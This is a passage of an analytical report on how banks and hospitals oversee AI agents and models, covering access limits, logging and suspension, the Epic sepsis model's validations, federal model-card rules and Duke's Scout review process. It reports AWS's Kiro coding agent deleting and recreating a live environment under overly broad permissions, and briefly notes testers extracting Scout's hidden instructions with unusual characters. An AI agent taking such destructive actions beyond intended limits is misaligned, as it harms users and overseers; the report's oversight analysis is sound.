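Banks have also split over agents that write software. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, then restricted AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit. Deutsche's rule gives developers a reason to check the code, but it doesn't detect faults. Under Goldman's restriction, most users can at least read the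 code the tool writes.

When banks do apply the old tests to agents, the results need careful interpretation. In a July research note, JPMorgan described eight agents that classify market conditions and shift investments accordingly. In a back-test covering roughly two decades, all eight beat a conventional mix of stocks and bonds on a risk-adjusted basis. But the agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose training data probably describe what happened in those decades, so the back-test may overstate how well the agents would perform in the future.

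### Controls from outside model validation

Banks have always had to guard against mistakes and occasional theft by employees. They limit what each clerk can do, require a second signature on large payments, keep records, and block the accounts of people they no longer trust. These controls carry over well to AI agents because they don't depend on knowing how the agent works.

An access limit works even if nobody knows the agent's error rate. If the payment system accepts no more than 50 payments a day from the agent, each of up to $10,000, the agent can't misdirect more than $500,000 in a day. The payment system has to enforce the limit, because the model may not follow one that is only written in its prompt.

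Access limits are also almost the only control a bank has over other people's agents, which it can't validate. In October, PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) described big US banks that let customers' agents view accounts but not move money on their own. Morgan Stanley is opening its stock-plan systems to agents built by its corporate clients, mainly to let them retrieve data. Deciding how much access to grant is harder inside a bank, where an agent with no access is useless. Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, called how much to grant "an open question", according to HR Grapevine (2025), and thought banks might have to decide case by case.

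Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework describes two ways for a person to oversee an agent. With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each action before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, a person watches the agent and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The OCC suggests choosing between them based partly on the volume of actions and whether the bank can reverse them.

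High volumes can make it impractical for people to approve each action. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). Checking each result for 30 seconds would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight hours each. A bank with such volumes will have to reserve individual approval for actions it can't undo and check a sample of the rest.

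*Logging* means recording what the agent read, which tools it used, what it did and who approved it. The validator needs this record because she can't rely on the model's own explanation. Brokerage regulators also want agents' decisions recorded, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026). BNY gives each agent its own login, which helps because the log may not show who did what when an agent works through an employee's login.

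*Suspension* is harder for an agent than for a scorecard because the agent may be halfway through a task, such as having debited one account without crediting the other. Whoever stops it needs a way to finish or reverse the partial work, and enough trained people to take over its queue. The OCC suggests that banks test these arrangements for the more autonomous systems, and a drill would be inexpensive and informative. If an agent makes a payment every 30 seconds, each hour it keeps running after the first bad payment allows 120 more payments.

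### Why the simpler agent can be riskier

Some invented numbers show how the OCC's simple rule-based agent could be riskier than a sophisticated drafting tool.

Suppose a rule-based program makes 2,000 transfers a day of $50,000 each, and sends one in 10,000 to the wrong account. That is one wrong transfer every five days, or $10,000 a day on average. The memo writer drafts 200 memos a day and makes a serious error in one out of 20, but underwriters catch nine in ten of the bad drafts, so only one a day gets through. Most bad memos won't change the loan decision, so assume each one that gets through costs the bank $2,000 on average. The program's expected loss is then five times the memo writer's, even though its error rate is 500 times lower.

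The ranking depends on how many bad drafts the underwriters catch. If they catch only half, five get through each day and the expected losses are equal.

Averages also don't show the worst case. One wrong rule could misdirect a whole day's transfers, or $100 million, before anyone noticed, while losing that much through the memo writer would take a long run of bad loans. The bank might recover some of the money, so it makes sense for the OCC to include reversibility among its suggested rating factors, along with the scope of the agent's permissions. The bank should also rate the agent again whenever its permissions change, even if the model hasn't changed.

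### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Banks have published little about failures of their own agents. A better-documented case comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider that many banks depend on and that has far more engineering experience than most of its customers.

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers allowed Kiro, the company's own coding agent, to make changes to a live system. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cited four people familiar with the matter, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed. Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the user's permissions. Such changes normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers did not require it in this case.

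Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon had also told the newspaper that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

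The two accounts agree on most of what matters for oversight, including that the agent had broader permissions than it should have had and that nobody else checked the change first. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the system by hand, but the rule requiring a second person's approval was meant to prevent this kind of mistake, and it didn't apply to the agent. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, although, as The Stack pointed out, it didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

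More testing of the model might not have helped. Engineers routinely delete and rebuild test environments, and it is often the quickest way to fix one. A validator who saw Kiro propose this in a test might reasonably have marked it correct. It became a serious mistake because the agent could do it to a system customers were using. A review of the engineer's permissions could have found the fault beforehand, without anyone studying the model.

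Accounts conflict over how often Amazon's AI tools have been involved in disruptions. Employees told the Financial Times about an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In March, Fortune (2026) described internal documents, seen by other news organisations, that had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". The reference was removed before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause.

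Outsiders can't settle this, but it shows why agents' failures are hard to count. An organisation that classifies them all as user error will record no agent failures. A bank would learn more by recording both that an agent carried out the action and that a person had given it too much access.

### Who is responsible for the whole agent

The knowledge needed to oversee an agent like Kiro would be spread across a bank. Cybersecurity staff manage logins, technology staff approve changes to live systems, operations staff see the daily results, and model validators understand how the language model fails. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) found a similar problem when it examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. Their change management and control checks were often fragmented across departments. Their login and access systems had not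 adjusted to agents, and many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess them.

APRA also criticised firms for treating AI as "just another technology". The Kiro outage partly supports treating it that way, because an ordinary rule for software changes might have prevented the outage. The old rules are often good enough, but someone has to notice that an agent is now doing the work they cover, and that it may be working too fast for the usual checks.

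BNY's arrangement looks sensible on this point, since model risk staff take part in the approval and each agent has a named supervisor. It is probably weakest at overseeing what changes after approval. BNY is exploring a tool that would let any employee record a workflow and get draft instructions for a new agent in about an hour. If the bank goes ahead, the number of agents could grow much faster than the number of people qualified to review them.

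A bank can check whether its departments are keeping up with one another by comparing the permissions reviewers approved for each agent with the permissions the agent has today. If 25 out of 100 agents can now do things that no reviewer approved, a quarter of the reviews are out of date, even though the inventory may still show 100% coverage.

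## The Epic sepsis model: what hospitals learned from a narrow model

US bank regulators told banks in writing how to check their models. Hospitals had much less guidance and learned a lot from one product, a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems. Epic sells electronic health record software, which hospital staff use to look up test results, order drugs and write notes. The alarm is a narrow model whose predictions anyone with the hospital's records can check, and it performed poorly when outsiders checked it.

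### An alarm built into the record system

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% rise in mortality, so even a few hours' warning would be valuable. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimated a patient's risk from what staff had already entered in the record. Like many credit scorecards, it was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set a threshold above which it alerted staff.

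The model was easy to adopt because it came inside Epic's record system and already had the live connection to hospital data that a rival product would have needed. Hundreds of hospitals used it, relying largely on Epic's own performance figures. Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases by risk, and validators also use it for scorecards.

### The Michigan test

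*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), published three years after the release, reports a test of the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The researchers did not need access to Epic's method. They compared the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, from December 2018 to October 2019, with which patients had developed sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, where guessing would have given 0.5.

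The researchers counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert, which divides the hospital stays like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct. Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if the software alerted them only once per stay. That is roughly half the number they would have had to assess if they had chosen patients at random, which is about fifteen.

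In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reported that Epic disputed the study, arguing that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital has to do before using the model. This only partly answers the criticism, because changing the alert threshold trades missed cases for false alarms but cannot change the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. If the model needed tuning at each hospital, Epic's own figures were also a poor guide to how it would perform at another hospital.

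Results varied widely at other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model also performed poorly in two county emergency departments. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reported that the AUC across several such studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan's result therefore did not show that the model was bad everywhere, and each hospital had to test the model to find out how well it worked there.

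### What counts as sepsis, and from when

Much of the dispute was about definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher called imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis but not when it began, which hospitals need to know to judge whether a warning came early enough.

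Even when the onset time is clear, validators can credit a model with a warning that nobody needed. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 2:00. A validator who measures from 2:00 will record nearly two hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

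The usual research definition, Sepsis-3, has its own weakness. It requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection, and researchers generally infer the suspicion from records of a culture (a test for microbes) and antibiotics. They therefore count a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated as not having had it, and would record an alarm for that patient as false.

### The revised model

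Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The first large outside test at several health systems appeared in February 2026, when Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 227,091 hospital visits. All four health systems had tuned the model first. To compare them, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

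| | Michigan | Oregon (OHSU) | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged patients per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The new model performed better than the old one at every site. At the same 60% setting, only 7% to 14% of the patients the old model flagged had sepsis. The new model's AUC also fell only slightly when the researchers measured from the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

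MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a flagged patient in Oregon was more likely to have sepsis because sepsis was more than three times as common there. A committee that compared only AUCs would misjudge how much work the alarm would create. Thresholds also do not transfer between hospitals, since a score of 14 at Michigan served the same purpose as a score of 37 at Emory.

The workload also depends on how the hospital counts alerts. The figures above count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, and an alert is correct only when sepsis begins within 12 hours, staff face 21 to 35 alerts per true case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

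Wong, Currey and colleagues also had to exclude some patients, because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour, without a blood count. If these count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.6 × 0.7) instead of 60%. The researchers tested the model while staff were acting on its alerts, so an alert could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that later defined the patient as septic. They found no rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large distortion unlikely. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

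By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it locally and found it worked well enough. But hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them locally, so many probably never acted on the fault that outside researchers had found.

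### Committees and a federal label

Statisticians had long advised testing a prediction model wherever people meant to use it, and the sepsis model gave hospitals a prominent example of what could happen if they didn't. A hospital can run a model on past patients, or let it score current patients silently, and count the hits and false alarms before any alert reaches a nurse. The hospital has to decide in advance how to define sepsis, how to set the time of onset and what unit to count, since each choice can change the result.

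Hospitals also set up committees to approve algorithms, probably partly because of the sepsis model. Federal rules then gave these committees information about the algorithms to review. In December 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalised the HTI-1 rule, which set what HHS (2023) described as first-of-its-kind transparency requirements for AI in certified health software. Hospitals need certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so developers had good reason to comply.

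From January 2025, a developer whose certified software offered a predictive tool had to disclose 31 facts about it, called *source attributes*. They include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds the tool's output, intended uses and out-of-scope uses, all in plain language that users can access from the software. People came to call this disclosure a *model card*, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online handbook, describes the attributes as a required item on an intake checklist for clinical AI tools at academic medical centres. It also says that the rule led several major centres to adopt model cards as a standard format.

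A model card alone would not have prevented the sepsis problem, because hospitals already had the developer's AUC, and it misled them. The card's other entries might have helped more. A committee that read "billing codes" under the outcome and "antibiotic orders" under the inputs could have guessed that the AUC was too high, if a member knew why those entries mattered.

HTI-1 covered some language models. It applied to technology that learns relationships from training data and supports decisions with a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, whatever its purpose. A language model that suggests diagnoses inside the record software clearly fits this definition. One that turns a conversation into a note may not, because a note is not obviously any of those five outputs. A chatbot that staff open in a separate browser window is not part of the certified software,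 so it falls outside the rule. Even for a covered tool, the entry for performance depends on somebody having measured the tool's performance against some standard.

### The end of the disclosures

The disclosures are about to become voluntary. On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, finalised the HTI-5 rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on AI in health care, reports that from 28 December the rule removes the 31 attributes and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools.

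ONC had proposed cutting 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule cut only 14, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), but it still dropped the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the expected savings at $1.55 billion for the whole rule, including the removal of the model cards.

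ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal rules against discrimination. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC had also said in its proposal that it knew of no public evidence that the cards had led hospitals to remove bad algorithms or test them on local data. It is reasonable to ask for evidence that a disclosure rule has such effects, but this one had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it, and hospitals seldom publish their reasons for rejecting a product.

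The point about clinicians is weaker. Most of the public comments opposed removing the cards, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety staff. A committee deciding whether to buy the tool can use a description of its training data, even though a nurse has no use for one during a shift. Nonalgorithmic also points out that many decision-support tools inside the health record fall outside the FDA's device review.

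Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, and ask again at each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting them. A small rural hospital has less leverage over its record vendor and fewer staff to test the model locally instead, so the loss will affect it most.

### Notes and messages have no onset time

The Michigan researchers could test the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays because a computer could identify from the records which patients had developed sepsis. The definition of sepsis was debatable, but once they had chosen one, nobody had to reread every chart. Like a credit memo, a note that a language model drafts after a clinic visit has no such outcome to check against. Someone has to compare it with a recording of the visit, if the hospital kept one. At five minutes each, checking 38,455 notes would take about 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of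 one person's work.

Drafted messages can be even harder to check. If a patient reads in a reply that a swollen leg can wait, and a doctor later finds a blood clot, the hospital may trace the mistake to the reply. But most poor replies will go unnoticed, because the patient recovers anyway or goes to another doctor.

Hospitals can instead record overrides, as US regulators once asked banks to do. Medicare has such a record for a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, according to figures that Nonalgorithmic cites, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. That gap is large enough to justify an investigation, though it doesn't prove that the clinicians were right each time. Edits to an AI-drafted note are harder to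 interpret, because a doctor may rewrite one sentence for style and leave a wrong dose in the next.

Local testing matters even more for language models because outside studies are slow. The Michigan study of the first sepsis model took about three years to publish, and the multi-site study of the second took more than three. A vendor may retire a language model sooner than that, so a hospital that waits for a published evaluation of its note-writing model will probably be using a different model by the time the study appears.

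## US hospitals moving from predictive to generative AI

The American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys hospitals about their information technology every year. In 2024 it asked how they checked their predictive models and whether they used generative AI, so researchers could compare hospitals that had practice checking narrow models with hospitals that did not. This is about the closest the evidence comes to a direct test of inherited oversight, but it shows when hospitals adopted generative AI, not how many faults they found in it.

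*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports survey answers from 2,174 hospitals, about half of those surveyed, weighted to represent all general hospitals outside the federal government. By mid-2024, 31.5% of hospitals used a language model built into their electronic health record, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The remaining 43.7% planned to later, had no plans to, or did not know.

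### Experience with prediction and early adoption

Among hospitals with machine-learning prediction in their records, 52.8% already used generative AI, compared with 4.5% of hospitals with no predictive models. The shares using it or planning to start within a year were 73.5% and 15.0%, respectively.

Much of that gap comes from differences other than experience. Large, rich hospitals buy more of both kinds of AI, and Epic sells both to its customers. Nearly half of Epic's hospitals (48.8%) used generative AI, compared with 15.6% of those that used its rival Oracle. Everson and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate the gap between hospitals with similar recorded traits other than experience, which was 26.2 percentage points (95% interval 16.8 to 35.6).

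The true effect of experience could be larger or smaller than estimated. The regression also controlled for how hospitals evaluated their predictive models and where they got them. Both are part of a hospital's experience, so controlling for them may have removed some of the effect the regression was meant to measure. But it could not adjust for anything the AHA did not ask about, such as a chief information officer's enthusiasm for AI, which could lead a hospital to buy both kinds.

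Hospitals whose records contained only older statistical models don't fit the idea that more experience leads to earlier adoption. They had some experience with prediction, but only 9.7% of them used generative AI. Another 65.4% planned to within a year, by far the highest share of any group.

The 26-point gap is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's view of prior knowledge, but a hospital can become very good at installing software without getting better at finding its faults.

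### The hospitals that checked most

The AHA also asked what share of their predictive models hospitals had evaluated on their own data. It listed three practices: checking accuracy, checking for bias (for example, whether false alarms are more common for some groups of patients) and monitoring after launch. Everson and colleagues credited a hospital with a practice if it covered most or all of its models. Among hospitals with predictive models, the results were:

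| Practices | Share of these hospitals | Used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| One | 9.7% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Two | 11.0% | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| All three | 46.7% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

Similar shares of hospitals with one practice (79%) and with all three (80%) were using generative AI or planning to. Among the hospitals using it or planning to, 78% of the one-practice group had already started, compared with 50% of the three-practice group. After regression adjustment, this 28-point gap fell to 12.1 points (interval 4.5 to 19.6).

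Hospitals with one evaluation practice were more likely to be early adopters than hospitals with three, but hospitals with none had the lowest rate of current use. Everson and colleagues' summary, that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to be early adopters, therefore fits the first comparison but not the second. The group with no practices probably also includes hospitals where the person who filled in the form did not know what anyone had checked.

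The 12-point difference has at least two possible explanations. Everson and colleagues suggest that some of the hospitals planning to start within a year were cautious. They could have installed a language model, but they had a record of checking everything and wanted better evidence first. If so, the habit of evaluating narrow models carried over and slowed their adoption of generative AI, as one would hope with a good validation team.

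The other reading is that some different trait made hospitals both evaluate more and start later. For-profit ownership is the obvious candidate. Only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals used generative AI in 2024, while 51.4% planned to within a year. They made up less than a seventh of all hospitals, but these figures imply that they were 28% of the planners and 3% of the current users. For-profit hospitals also reported the most evaluation. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief on the same survey, give these shares of hospitals that evaluated most or all of their predictive models in 2024:

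| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Nonprofit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| Government | 53% | 43% | 48% |

The regression controlled for ownership, so for-profit ownership itself cannot easily explain the 12 points that remain. The regression also controlled for size, teaching status, rural location, membership of a hospital chain, record vendor, operating margin, the share of patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), unpaid care, payment schemes, and the type and source of the predictive models.

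A hospital's chain might still explain some of them. If head office decides for a hundred hospitals, the survey counts one decision a hundred times, and the interval is too narrow. Among for-profit hospitals that used predictive models, the share with self-developed ones fell from 83% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. Hundreds of hospitals are unlikely to have dropped their own models separately in one year, and Chang and colleagues attribute some of the large swings in the survey to decisions by whole hospital systems.

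A hospital may also have started using generative AI late because its vendor was late to offer it. Hospitals that got predictive AI from their electronic health record vendor were 22.4 percentage points more likely to be already using generative AI, rather than planning to, than hospitals that got models only from elsewhere. This gap is nearly twice the one between hospitals with one evaluation practice and those with three. Everson and colleagues conclude that the record vendor and the money to buy tools may drive adoption more than a hospital's ability to evaluate them. This seems right, though careful evaluation may still delay adoption modestly.

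The timing of adoption does not measure the quality of oversight. A hospital that started in 2025 may have spent the extra year testing the tool on its own patients or waiting for a software update, and one that started in 2023 may have run a careful pilot. The AHA's data do not distinguish between these cases.

### Generative AI overtakes prediction

By the next survey, from April to October 2025, most of the waiting was over. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. (The 69% is from the paper's tables. The text gives 66% at one point, which is the share of hospitals that used both.)

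The share of hospitals with generative AI built into the health record nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, which is more than hospitals had planned. Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but it also counts generative AI outside the record, which the AHA did not ask about in 2024. The figures for predictive AI in the record are also hard to compare between years. Chang and colleagues put it at 71% of hospitals in 2024, and the 2025 figure was 57%, but that many hospitals probably did not abandon their predictive tools in a year. The 2024 question also counted apps that staff open from the record, and some hospitals may have reported these separately in 2025.

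AI scribes, which turn a recorded conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note, were the most common use of generative AI, at 73% of hospitals. Hospitals also used generative AI to suggest billing codes (45%), write messages to patients (42%), draft discharge summaries (34%) and run chatbots for patients (32%).

Some hospitals that adopted generative AI had no oversight of predictive AI to build on. About 12% of all hospitals, or roughly one in six of those using generative AI, used it without any predictive AI. Nearly two in five hospitals without predictive models now had generative ones. Critical access hospitals, Medicare's term for the smallest remote hospitals, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI after adjustment, but were not clearly behind in using generative AI. An AI scribe needs a microphone and a subscription, whereas a model that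 predicts sepsis needs years of tidy patient data. The staff who looked after that data would also have been the natural people to test the scribe.

### Fewer models of their own

Hospitals also got generative AI from different sources than predictive AI. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 74% had models from their record vendor, 68% had models from another company, and 55% had developed some themselves. Among those using generative AI, 61% had tools from their record vendor, 85% had tools from another company, and 29% had developed their own. The 29% may be an overestimate, because Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means changes to a commercial model, such as writing prompts for it.

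The shift from in-house models to outside tools makes faults somewhat harder for hospitals to detect and much harder to correct. Suppose a hospital team built its own model to predict which patients will be readmitted, and finds that it misses patients who speak little English. The team can check the training data, see that it included few of these patients, add more and retrain the model. If the same team finds that an AI scribe from an outside vendor leaves out what an interpreter said, it can measure how often this happens if it has the recordings, but it cannot find the cause or fix it.

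The team will also deal with more companies. Among hospitals with AI for drafting patient messages, 77% got it only from their health record vendor, while 83% of hospitals with patient chatbots got them only from other sources. The team may be able to export every message from the health record, but the chatbot company may keep conversations on its own servers and release them only if the contract requires it.

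Hospitals that developed their own predictive models were also more likely to evaluate models locally for accuracy and bias, according to a MedTech Dive report on an analysis of the 2023 survey. Building models may teach people to distrust them, or the hospitals that build models may be the ones that can afford data scientists. If the first explanation is right, hospitals that rent all their generative tools will slowly lose the skill of checking them.

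Most hospitals already licensed many of their predictive models from vendors, so this change is smaller than it may seem. But outsiders could test a licensed model, such as Epic's sepsis alarm, against patients' records, which they can't do with an AI scribe's notes.

### What hospitals check

Hospitals' local evaluation of predictive models has become more thorough. According to Chang and colleagues, the share of hospitals using these models that had checked all or most of them for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and for bias from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 58% monitored all or most of their models after launch. The share that checked at least some models hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from hospitals that already checked some models and began checking more.

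Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and some may count a brief look at the vendor's dashboard as an evaluation. Each respondent was supposed to be the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, but 15% did not know how many models had been checked for accuracy, 18% did not know how many had been monitored, and 21% did not know how many had been checked for bias.

A lack of people in charge does not explain this. Two-thirds of the hospitals had a committee or task force for predictive AI. 74% named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to that of banks, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors form three separate lines of defence. But a bank's three lines have different jobs, whereas four groups accountable for the same evaluation may each assume that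 another has done it.

Equivalent figures for generative AI are much harder to find. In 2025 the AHA asked hospitals which generative tools they had, what they used them for and who made them, but the questions behind Richwine and colleagues' figures did not cover whether anyone had tested the tools. If the AHA did ask, the answers would be less informative than those about predictive models. A hospital that says it has checked a sepsis model for accuracy has probably compared its alarms with actual sepsis cases, whereas one that says it has checked an AI scribe may have compared 500 notes with recordings or asked ten doctors whether they liked it.

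A tool still needs testing even when staff use it widely. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that adoption, efficiency and safety did not consistently improve together. Some tools produced text that was good on average but still contained errors with serious consequences.

### Duke's committee and the Scout search tool

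Duke Health, in North Carolina, had one of the better-known review systems for predictive models. Its Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight Committee sets checkpoints that a model must pass on its way from development to use. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that the system covered 52 models when its designers published it. According to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, one of the system's four phases is *silent evaluation*, in which staff do not see the model's results.

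In a talk summarised in *Key takeaways from Stanford’s symposium on AI for Data Science*, Michael Pencina of Duke's medical school acknowledged that the usual metrics for predictive AI do not suit generative AI and that human evaluation does not scale.

Duke had to deal with this when it built Scout, a language-model tool that answers a clinician's question about one patient's record and links each claim to the note or test result behind it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scout spread. The researchers work at Duke, mostly in the institute that built and runs Scout, so they were studying their own product, but they are unusually open about its faults.

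Duke kept the staged approach but replaced silent evaluation with a randomised trial, which ran from September to December 2025. Silent evaluation would not have worked because Scout does nothing until somebody asks it a question. During the trial, Duke also gave access to volunteers who had signed consent forms under a research protocol. In the trial, Scout cut task time by 37.6% with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Reviewers checked 187 of its claims and found no invented content, but a sample of that size can only rule out rates above about 1.6% with 95% confidence.

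A security review followed in early 2026. The ABCDS committee confirmed Scout on 27 April, seven months after the first volunteers began using it. On 9 July, Duke opened it to 8,306 clinicians' accounts, but required the clinicians to take a course of about eleven minutes first. By 6 August, 2,635 people had given it 80,465 tasks.

The testing found several faults:

- Security testers tried to pull out one patient's data while working in another's record and failed. But they found that an early version of Scout left it to the health record system to decide which patients a user could see, and that a trick with unusual characters could reveal more of Scout's hidden instructions than its builders intended.
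- In April, clinicians who were testing a prompt for discharge summaries noticed that Scout sometimes misread written descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only people who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. The fix was to make Scout copy medication details word for word and do no dose calculations, first in that prompt and later for all users.
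- In May, the builders found that if one part of Scout failed halfway through a search, Scout could in principle write an answer with no evidence behind it. It checked for evidence too early in the process. They moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that now run before every new release.

Yeh and colleagues credit these discoveries to the security review, the clinicians and the builders' own testing, and none to the ABCDS committee. The evidence fault was found after the committee had confirmed Scout. The committee may still be useful, because a project team that expects a committee review may test more thoroughly. But finding the dose error required a clinician to read drug notes line by line, and a committee that meets to review a file would have been very unlikely to catch it.

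Duke could also correct the faults within weeks because it had built everything in Scout except the underlying language models. A hospital renting a similar product would have had to persuade the vendor to correct them.

### Reviewing prompts instead of models

In an inventory Scout is one system. In practice its users wrote 46,485 different prompts, and each one could fail in its own way. Duke's main addition was therefore a second layer of review for prompts that people save and reuse, which grows stricter as more people use them:

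| Who uses the saved prompt | What Duke requires |
|---|---|
| One person | That person checks every answer |
| About 1 to 5 people | More than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance, on at least five patients |
| About 6 to 20 people | At least 30 test runs, which also cover safety, with the results sent to the institute that runs Scout |
| Everyone eligible | Approval by the health system, then continuing automated checks, some of them by another language model |

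Spending the most effort on the prompts that reach the most patients is sensible, but the early thresholds are low. In a test on five patients, "more than 85%" means the prompt must be right for all five. A prompt that gets 30% of patients wrong would still pass about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Thirty runs without an error only rule out error rates above roughly 10%. Yeh and colleagues call the thresholds pragmatic and note that nobody has independently validated them. Reach is also a poor guide to how much harm an error could do. A prompt that one cancer specialist uses to summarise chemotherapy could do more harm than a popular one that lists vaccinations.

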